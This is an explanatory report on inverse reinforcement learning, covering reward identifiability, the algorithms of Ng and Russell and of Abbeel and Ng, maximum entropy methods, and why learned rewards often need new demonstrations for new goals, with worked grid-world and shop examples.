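# Inverse reinforcement learning and why rewards learned from demonstrations need new demonstrations for each new task

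## What a reward, a demonstration and a new task are

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for better ones. A machine can then practise until its behaviour gets high numbers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the two main uses researchers have since found for it. One is to build machines that share an expert's preferences. In a well-known case, researchers inferred a skilled helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from the resulting reward. The other is to predict behaviour, such as the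 route a taxi driver will take.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert performing a task, either as a series of states and actions or as video. Demonstrations are expensive, and recent papers on robot learning object that IRL needs new ones for every new task. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as a new task.

### Decision processes

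Most of this research describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, dynamics T(s' | s, a), a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability that action a leads from state s to state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

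A planning exercise about a small shop, from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), includes all the parts. The state is the number of items on the shelf, which holds at most two. Each morning the owner chooses an action, the number of items to order. Then no customers come (probability 0.1), one comes (0.7) or two come (0.2), and whatever remains is the next morning's stock. The textbook uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each item ordered costs 1, and the owner also pays the square of the difference between the goods on hand and the day's demand, so leftover stock and unmet demand both add to the cost.

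A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. On the last day, with an empty shelf, ordering nothing costs 1.5 on average, ordering one item 1.3, and ordering two 3.1. Over three days the best policy turns out to be simple: order one item when the shelf is empty, and otherwise nothing. An owner who starts with an empty shelf and follows it can expect a total cost of 3.7. The expected total from a given state onwards is the value of that state under the policy π, written in rewards as

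V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts. With γ at 1 every later reward counts in full, as in the three-day shop. An optimal policy π* is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Writing V* for its value, it picks in each state the action that maximises

R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V*(s'), with the sum running over the possible next states s'.

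Both R and T appear in that expression. The owner's habit of ordering one item depends on both what the owner wants and how customers behave, and the habit alone is not enough to separate the two.

### Learning from a reward, and learning the reward

The shop's owner knows the demand probabilities and can calculate the best policy. Reinforcement learning is for the more common case where the dynamics are unknown. The agent tries an action, observes the reward and the next state, and shifts its policy towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Someone still has to supply the reward function R. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the standard methods, which learn no model of the dynamics, are single-task learners: a fixed reward function defines one task, and the resulting policy is only for that task. These methods are therefore tied to one task even when the reward is supplied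 rather than learned from demonstrations.

Writing R by hand is harder than it sounds. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car on a motorway near a junction where another car is merging. A designer might give +1 for each action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars and −1 for each that increases it. But this reward ignores whether the car keeps safe gaps in front and behind. The designer has to add a term for each such requirement and weigh it against the others by trial and error.

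IRL uses an expert's behaviour in place of a hand-written reward formula. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The input is a decision process with the reward missing, together with the expert's policy or some demonstrations. The output is a reward function that best explains them. Most algorithms alternate between revising the reward estimate and improving a policy under it until both converge.

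Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstration. Each method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit, and much of the field's history consists of proposals for such a principle.

The problem statement also specifies whose behaviour is used, and in which task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert "demonstrating the task that we want to learn to perform". The target task is the one on which the learned reward will be used. In this classical setting, a demonstration of the target task is part of the input by assumption, not a requirement discovered by experiment.

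### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning uses demonstrations more directly, without learning a reward. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, much as one would train a classifier on labelled photographs. The method is simple and widely used. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which a small error takes the learner into a state that the expert seldom visited. Because the learner has few examples for that state, it errs again and drifts further from the states in the demonstrations.

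The usual remedies for cloning's errors require more input from the expert. DAgger runs the learner's own policy, has the expert give the right action for each state the learner reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains. Other methods call in the expert whenever the learner's confidence drops below a threshold. The objection that IRL needs many demonstrations therefore applies at least as much to cloning.

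IRL has an advantage over cloning when circumstances change. Suppose trade at the shop collapses, so that no customers come on eight days in ten and only one comes on each of the other two. A clone of the owner's old habit would still order an item whenever the shelf is empty, at an average cost of 1.8 each time. A learner that had recovered the cost formula and knew the new demand would find that leaving the shelf empty costs only 0.2 a day, and would stop ordering. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot has only copied an expert's right turn at one crossing, it won't know what to do at a crossing the expert never reached, but if it has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

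Arora and Doshi say that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. They say a learner that shares the expert's environment and goals can use the reward as it is. If the two differ mildly, for example because the learner's world contains some extra states, the reward is a useful basis but has to be extended. They don't claim that the reward will work for a learner with a different goal.

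### Three ways a task can be new

Suppose a robot arm has used demonstrations to learn a reward for closing a particular cupboard door. "A new task" could then mean three quite different things.

A new task may have changed dynamics, as when a weaker arm has to close the same door. Each push now moves the door less, so the old sequence of pushes leaves it ajar. If the learned reward depends on the door's angle, it is still correct, and the weaker arm can learn to shut the door by trial and error. But a reward for the expert's brisk shove fits the original demonstrations equally well, and it would lead the weaker arm to attempt a movement it cannot make. IRL researchers usually mean changed dynamics when they write about transfer. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the field's aim as recovering rewards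 that carry over between environments with differing dynamics. They report that earlier work shows this is possible when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. So more demonstrations may be necessary, but they can come from environments other than the one where the reward will be used.

In a changed scene, the arm faces another door, with its handle on the other side, in a kitchen with different light. The goal is the same, but the reward function now has to give sensible values to states unlike those in the demonstrations. Whether it does depends on its inputs. A function of the hinge angle will probably work, but a function of raw camera images, fitted to a few recordings of a white door, may not. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) study this sort of variation, using mugs of different shapes as their example, and model it as a change in the states from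 which the task starts. They argue that traditional IRL cannot learn a reward that holds across such variations from a handful of target-task demonstrations, and that collecting enough for every case is impractical.

Suppose the goal changes, and the same arm must now open the same door in the same kitchen. The learned reward is highest when the door is closed, so an agent that maximises it will hold the door shut, and the better the agent learns, the more firmly it will do so. Reversing the sign of the reward might work here, but only because a person who knows that opening is the opposite of closing has supplied information that the demonstrations did not contain. Reversing the sign would not produce a reward for a task such as hanging a towel on the handle.

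Real cases mix these kinds of novelty. For example, a heavier door in another room changes both the scene and the dynamics. The distinction is still useful because we can infer little about one kind from evidence about another.

### The claim, and a first answer

The claim that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs new demonstrations for each new task comes from people who build reward models, a newer kind of system. In this report, a reward model is a trained network that scores a robot's behaviour, usually given a description of the task. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose. IRL uses a reward to explain demonstrated behaviour, whereas reward models directly score how far a task has advanced, and the behaviour they score need not resemble the demonstrator's.

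Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, present a model that scores a video of a robot against a written instruction. In their review of earlier work they write that methods which learn rewards from demonstrations, or from expert or goal states, "require new target-task demonstrations to reward unseen tasks". They mean seven works:

- Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000
- Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning of 2004, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features
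- maximum entropy IRL, by Ziebart and colleagues (2008), which picks the least committal explanation that fits the demonstrations
- guided cost learning, by Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), which puts a neural network in place of the weighted sum
- generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon (2016), in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and its output serves as the reward
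- adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), which gives such a classifier a form from which a reusable reward can emerge
- variational inverse control with events (VICE), by Fu and colleagues (2018), which learns from examples of the wanted outcome

VICE fits the sentence only loosely, since a picture of a finished task is not a demonstration of how to do it.

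*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model trained on more than a million robot and human recordings, makes the more careful claim that "most IRL methods" need expert demonstrations specific to the task, and new ones whenever the task or the specification of the reward changes. It cites the same seven works and four more. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent papers would be. Both passages describe the literature rather than report an experiment. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues test against their own all take language as input, and none of the seven methods is among them. Some support comes from Liu and Zhang, who work on IRL themselves. Their table of what different approaches require marks demonstrations of the target task as necessary for traditional IRL, for meta-IRL (which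 trains on many tasks so as to adapt quickly to another) and for their own method.

Zhang and colleagues call a task "unseen" if it requires a new sequence of actions, if the images look different, or if it needs a new instruction. The claim about unseen tasks therefore covers both changed scenes and changed goals. In one of their examples, a model that has seen doors being opened must score the closing of one. The claim might also cover a weaker arm, if the arm has to move differently.

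Classical methods need new demonstrations when the goal changes because the reward function they learn, R(s, a), takes the state and action as inputs but not the goal. When a door is half open, closing it and opening it require different actions, but R(s, a) returns the same values whichever goal is intended. Both actions could be optimal only if the function favored neither, and then it could not be used to learn either task. Demonstrations of closing do not help to choose a reward for opening unless something links the two goals. That link could be a new demonstration, a picture of the finished state, or an instruction z added as an input, R(s, a, z), if training has covered enough tasks for z to be meaningful. When the dynamics change, new demonstrations are not always needed, since the old reward can remain correct. When the scene changes, the need for new demonstrations depends on what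 the reward function takes as input and how varied the original demonstrations were.

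## The first methods for inferring a reward, 1998 to 2004

IRL first appeared in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). Russell wanted to determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances and, where needed, measurements of what it senses and a model of its surroundings. Two papers turned this idea into algorithms, in 2000 and 2004, but their experiments used less variety, inferring each reward from one expert in one environment.

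Control engineers had asked a similar question much earlier. In optimal control, an engineer uses a cost and the dynamics of a machine to calculate the best way to steer it. Inverse optimal control is the problem of finding the cost from the steering rule. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces the topic to Rudolf Kalman, who worked out in 1964 exactly when a linear steering rule is optimal for some quadratic cost. The same paper distinguishes the two fields by what the learner receives, which is the optimal policy itself in inverse optimal control and noisy demonstrations without the dynamics in IRL. The first IRL algorithms do not fit this distinction neatly, since they also assumed a complete policy and known dynamics. Economists had worked on related questions too. Russell's reference list includes Thomas Sargent's 1978 paper on firms'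 demand for labour and a 1994 paper in which John Rust asks whether people plan as the mathematics of optimal decisions prescribes.

### The hope for transfer

Ng and Russell had two reasons for wanting to infer a reward. One was scientific, since a biologist can learn only by observation how a foraging bee weighs nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators. The other was that a reward is difficult to write by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also quotes their view that a reward often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does.

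Ng and Russell also hoped that rewards would transfer. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts, they took the reward function, rather than the policy, to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Four years later, Abbeel and Ng repeat the phrase and call it a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning. "Presupposition" seems the right word, because neither paper tests the claim. The claim is also about the expert's real reward, while an IRL algorithm returns some reward that fits the expert's behaviour, which may be a different one. So even if the claim is true, the reward the algorithm returns could fail to transfer.

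### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell's first result describes exactly which rewards fit a given policy. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so the reward can be written as a column of numbers R, one for each state. The matrix P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy π, and P_a contains the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts the derivation from the definition of an optimal action.

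The value of a state under π is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

V = R + γP_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would improve on it. The reward of the present state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that the expert's action must lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to, or P_π V ≥ P_a V. Putting in the expression for V gives

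(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 in every state, for every action a.

Ng and Russell stated this condition for an expert whose action has the same label in every state. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general form above. The condition is linear in R, so if two rewards fit the policy, their sum fits it too, and so does any positive multiple of either.

### Three cells in a row

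A very small world is enough to show what the condition allows. Three cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and the agent can move left or right. An agent that moves left in cell 1 or right in cell 3 runs into a wall and stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert always moves right. Working through the matrices leaves two inequalities:

R₂ ≤ R₃ and R₁ ≤ 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃.

| Reward in cells 1, 2, 3 | Value of cells 1, 2, 3 for an agent that always moves right | Fits the expert? |
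|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 8.1, 9, 10 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 10) | 81.9, 91, 100 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | Yes, like any other policy |
| (5, 0, 1) | 13.1, 9, 10 | No |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | No |

The reward (5, 0, 1) fails because an agent that stays in cell 1 by pushing against the wall collects 5 at every step, worth 50 in total, while the expert's walk to the right is worth only 13.1.

Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Martin points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that R and 5R explain the same behaviour, and another kind of change, potential shaping, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Constant rewards are easy to rule out. But (0, 1, 10) is neither a multiple of (0, 0, 1) nor a shifted copy of it. Only the first gives cell 2 any reward, and the expert's behaviour can't show which is correct. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016)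 lists this as a separate source of ambiguity, since the observed behaviour may be optimal under both candidates. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch write in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell had already noticed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

This does little harm as long as nothing changes, since an agent trained on either reward walks right. But if someone builds a wall between cells 2 and 3, an agent with the reward (0, 1, 10) will go to cell 2 and stay there, while an agent with the reward (0, −1, 1), which also fits the original demonstration, will never leave cell 1. Only the dynamics have changed, but the learner can't tell from the demonstration which reward is the true one.

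The natural reward for the task "reach cell 1" is (1, 0, 0), which the table shows is inconsistent with the expert's behavior. The only rewards that fit the expert and also make it best to walk left are constant, and an agent can learn neither task from a constant reward. By symmetry, always moving left is optimal when R₂ ≤ R₁ and R₃ ≤ 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₁, and combining these with the two earlier inequalities forces all three rewards to be equal. More recordings of the same expert would not help. A learner that knows the dynamics could solve "reach cell 1" at once if somebody told it the goal, but the old recordings do not contain that goal.

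### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell had to choose among the rewards that fit. They preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin, and among those they preferred small and simple ones. Their linear programme, a type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently, maximises

Σ_s min_a [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

where the minimum runs over the actions the expert does not take. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry may be larger in size than a cap R_max. Without the cap, one could widen the margin for ever by multiplying all the rewards. The weight λ sets the price of having rewards at all, and a high price pushes most of them to zero.

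In the three cells, with a cap of 1, the programme returns (−1, −1, 1) when λ is below 1.8, (−1, 0, 1) when λ is between 1.8 and 2, and (0, 0, 1) when λ is between 2 and 3.8. Most people would probably have guessed (0, 0, 1). When λ is above 3.8, the programme returns (0, 0, 0). The expert behaves the same way throughout, so whoever sets λ chooses between these answers. That may be a sensible way to choose, but it reflects a preference for simple rewards and adds no evidence about what the expert wants.

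The first experiment used a grid of five by five squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, the only reward is 1 at the top right, and each move north, south, east or west has a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. Ng and Russell used the linear programme to infer the reward from the optimal policy. As with the three cells, a higher λ produced a simpler reward. Larger grids are no longer difficult. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports 1.65 seconds for a grid of 16 by 16, and the best policy under the recovered reward matches the true one in 94% of the squares. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle to a new task, at least at this scale. The calculation used the best action in each of the 256 squares as input, and a new goal would need a new set of these actions.

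Their second algorithm is for worlds with too many states to list. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions and checks the optimality condition only at a sample of states. They tested it on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to get up a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the candidate rewards were weighted sums of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves. In one version, the car has to reach the hilltop, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it does. In the other, the goal is at the bottom of the valley, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The goal itself changes between the two versions, and the algorithm needed the optimal policy for each goal as a separate input.

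Both of these algorithms need the expert's whole policy, which is rarely available. The third works from recorded runs. It estimates how much reward the expert and a set of other policies would collect, chooses the reward weights that favour the expert most, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds it to the set and repeats. Ng and Russell tried it on a continuous square in which each move covers 0.2 of the side, plus some noise, and the only reward lies in one corner. They used 5,000 runs of 30 steps for each policy. The best policy under the fitted reward differed from the true best policy in 3% to 10% of cases, but the two were about equally good when measured by the true reward, presumably because they differed where the agent's direction hardly matters. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this version as an important first step, but not very practical or efficient.

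### Matching the expert's behaviour

Abbeel and Ng found a way round the ambiguity, which was to stop depending on the right reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s), where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then

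w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. It doesn't depend on the weights, so one can estimate it for the expert by averaging over recorded runs, without knowing what the expert wants.

The algorithm then goes as follows.

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
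2. Find the weights w, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, calculate its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

In the three-cell example, suppose each cell is a feature and every run starts in cell 1. The expert spends one step in cell 1, one in cell 2 and the rest in cell 3, so with discounting the expert's feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 8.1). If the learner's first policy is to always move left, its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0). The weights that best separate the two point from the learner's feature expectations towards the expert's, and are about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The best policy for that reward is to walk right, which matches the expert's feature expectations,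 so the algorithm stops. The final reward is negative in cell 1, although the expert may not have disliked being there.

Step 2 is the same calculation as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the "reward" as a classifier that tells the expert from the learner, while the learner looks for a policy that passes as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that doesn't need a support vector machine solver and converged slightly faster in their tests.

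When the algorithm stops, it has a collection of policies, and at least one of them is nearly as good as the expert under the true reward. A person can look through them and choose. The alternative is to mix them by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's. For such a mixture π the guarantee takes one line:

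|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

where w* stands for the true weights and μ_E for the expert's feature expectations. The line holds for every w* that the assumptions allow, so the learner never has to find out which one is true. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that the guarantee depends on matching feature expectations and not on recovering the reward.

This guarantee is of little use for a new goal, because it only ensures that the learner does as well as an expert who was pursuing a different one. On the same line of cells, with "reach cell 1" again as the new goal and weights (1, 0, 0), the expert who walks right earns 1, so the learner who matches the expert also earns 1. An agent that stayed in cell 1 would earn 10.

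A change of dynamics also breaks the guarantee, because the agent may no longer be able to match the expert's feature expectations. With a wall between cells 2 and 3, the closest match is an agent that divides its discounted time almost equally between cells 1 and 2, which is not the expert's goal. One could instead plan again with the final weights, but Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about them. Here they would send the agent to cell 2, which is right if the true reward was (0, 1, 10) and wrong if it was (0, −1, 1).

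### How many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within ε of the expert if the number of recorded runs m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Neither formula depends on the number of states. Ge says in the lecture *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the number of demonstrations required scales with the number of features, regardless of the size of the world or the complexity of the expert's policy. The bound on demonstrations is very conservative, though. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, it comes to about 19,000 demonstrations.

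The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. The first used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, each with a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action wherever one had been recorded and chose randomly elsewhere, and the other two learned a single rule of action for each block. IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few runs, on a chart that extends to 100,000. It needed fewer still when it was given the locations of the rewarded blocks. The algorithm also had the true dynamics from the start, because the experiments tested how often an expert must demonstrate a task "before we learn to perform the same task". They showed a saving within one task.

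### Five ways to drive

In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway at a fixed 25 metres per second, which was faster than all the other traffic. The car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded which of these five positions it was in and how far away the nearest car in its lane was. Copying the recorded path would not have worked, because the traffic was different each time. For each driving style, the researcher gave one two-minute demonstration, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

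| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
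| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The collision columns are estimated feature expectations from Abbeel and Ng. The learner reproduced every style recognisably, though not exactly. In the nasty style, it spent about 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47%. Nobody had written down a true reward, so the only ways to judge the result were to compare features and watch the videos.

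All five styles share the same simulator, actions and features. Only the goal differs, and the weight on collisions changes sign between the nice driver and the nasty one. A learner that kept the nice driver's reward would avoid the cars that the nasty driver wants to hit, so the researchers made a new demonstration for each style. Two minutes per demonstration was enough because somebody had already chosen 15 features that covered everything relevant to the five styles. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes something the features miss, the learner can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to what is missing. If a driver had wanted to keep away from lorries in particular, the learner would have had no feature for that preference, however long the demonstration.

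Features of this kind do help when the scene is new. Ge describes later work in which Abbeel and colleagues learned how a driver trades off sharp turns, smoothness and distance to obstacles in one car park, then used the same weights to plan routes in another. The learner received the second car park's map, the starting point and the destination. Ge also describes a four-legged robot that learned 25 weights from about 20 labelled footsteps on a simple training board, for use on terrain it had not trained on. Neither case needed a demonstration in the new place. In the car park, the destination could also change, because the planner took it as an input and IRL supplied only the driving style. Each style still had to be learned from its own demonstrations, with separate sets for a careful style, a sloppy style and a style that readily used reverse.

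Abbeel and Ng described each of their five motorway styles in a line or two of English, but the learner could not use these descriptions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects more generally that it is much easier to ask for coffee every morning at eight than to make coffee at eight for several days while a machine watches. Abbeel and Ng had seen part of the difficulty in 2004, when they remarked in a footnote that a reward may be easy to state in English and suggested "personal happiness" as the true reward for driving. They said the practical problem is writing such a reward as a function of the states.

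## Maximum entropy methods and the routes of taxi drivers, from 2008

Ng and Russell's 2000 condition assumes an expert who never makes a mistake. Suppose the expert in the three-cell world always moves right, except for one step left from cell 2. Both moves from cell 2 must then be optimal, so cells 1 and 3 must have the same value. The expert's other moves require cell 2 to be worth at least as much as cell 1, and cell 3 at least as much as cell 2, so all three values are equal. Only a constant reward fits, so this one mistake prevents the method from learning anything from the recordings.

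Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches the expert's feature expectations, tolerates the expert's mistakes but allows too many solutions. Usually no single optimal policy matches an imperfect expert's feature totals, so the learner has to mix several policies, and many different mixtures match those totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of motorway and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding motorways and bridges on every trip except one, in which it drives in circles on the motorway for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

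Drivers rarely choose the best route by any measure that a map records. Ziebart and colleagues cite a study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, under six conditions such as rush hour or fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition. Some of this variety may come from mistakes and some from preferences that the model's features don't capture. Either way, the learner needs a model in which an expert is likely, but not certain, to make good choices.

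### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that the expert takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliable the expert is, from random at 0 to almost perfect at very large values. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and updates it from the demonstrations with Bayes' rule. The result is a distribution over rewards, so in the three cells both (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 10) keep some probability. Ramachandran and Amir sample from this distribution with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which takes random steps from one reward to a neighbouring one and plans again only when the best policy changes. They prove that the learner should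 act on the mean of the distribution to minimize its average loss. In simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states with imperfect experts, their method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's. But it is hard to scale, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments.

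### The least committed explanation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe a path ζ, such as one drive across town, by its feature counts f_ζ, for example the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The reward of the path is the weighted sum θ·f_ζ. On average, the model's paths must have the same feature counts as the expert's, written f̃:

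Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃.

Many distributions over paths meet this condition. The principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957, selects the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). This distribution spreads probability as evenly as the condition allows, so it makes some paths more likely than others only as far as the feature counts require.

To find it, one attaches multipliers θ to the condition on the counts and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

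−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + μ = 0, and therefore P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. The multipliers θ turn out to be the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The best weights are those that make the expert's paths most probable. The average log-probability of the expert's paths is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

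∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. When every action has a certain outcome, L has no local peaks that could trap the search short of the best weights.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impossible on a real map. The algorithm gets the model's feature counts without a list:

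1. Choose some starting weights θ.
2. Work backwards from the destination and calculate, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from there to the destination.
3. In each state, give each action a probability equal to its share of that sum.
4. Work forwards from the start with these probabilities to find how often the model expects to visit each state.
5. Turn the visits into feature counts, subtract them from the expert's counts, and move θ in the direction of the difference.
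6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the counts match.

Assigning probabilities to whole paths rather than to individual actions changes the predictions. Suppose three routes to the same place have equal rewards, and two of them begin on the same road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities at each junction, as Bayesian IRL does, gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the others. That model may give a different split for the return trip, even though the roads and rewards are the same.

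### An expert with two routes

Suppose an expert drives to work by route A on 80% of trips and by route B on 20%. Under the maximum entropy model,

P(A)/P(B) = exp(r_A − r_B) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so r_A − r_B = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

A learner that starts with equal rewards predicts route A for half the trips. The gradient for A is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the learner raises A's reward until the difference between the two rewards reaches 1.39 and the gradient is zero. A method that required the expert to be perfect would have to treat the two routes as equally good.

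The expert's inconsistency also determines the scale of the reward. A perfect expert behaves the same way under R and 5R, but multiplying this expert's rewards by five would raise the share of trips on route A to 99.9%.

The absolute level of the rewards remains unknown, because rewards of 0 and −1.39 predict exactly the same behaviour as rewards of 100 and 98.61. The learner can't infer whether the expert would rather stay at home, since that was never an option. It also can't infer whether the expert prefers A because it is faster, because it has fewer left turns, or for some other reason. Only trips on other roads can separate these explanations, so researchers fit one set of weights to many different trips.

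### When outcomes are random

The 2008 formula is exact only when each action has one certain outcome, as a turn at a junction does. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along the path. Gleave and Toyer explain that this approximation leads to risk-seeking behavior, and they give the example of an agent that can choose between a long safe path and a risky shortcut.

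Suppose the safe path has a reward of 0, and the shortcut has a reward of 2 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −4. The approximation gives the shortcut a weight of 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻¹⁰, or about 3.7, and the safe path a weight of e⁰ = 1. It therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut about 79% of the time, even though the shortcut is worse on average. This error arises because the formula treats the successful trip as something the agent can choose, when the agent can only choose to take the shortcut and risk the bad outcome.

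Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, correct this. They maximise the causal entropy, which is the uncertainty about each action given only the states and actions up to that moment, because later states can't influence an earlier action. The solution resembles ordinary planning, with a softened maximum in place of the usual one. Without discounting it is

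Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s'), V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

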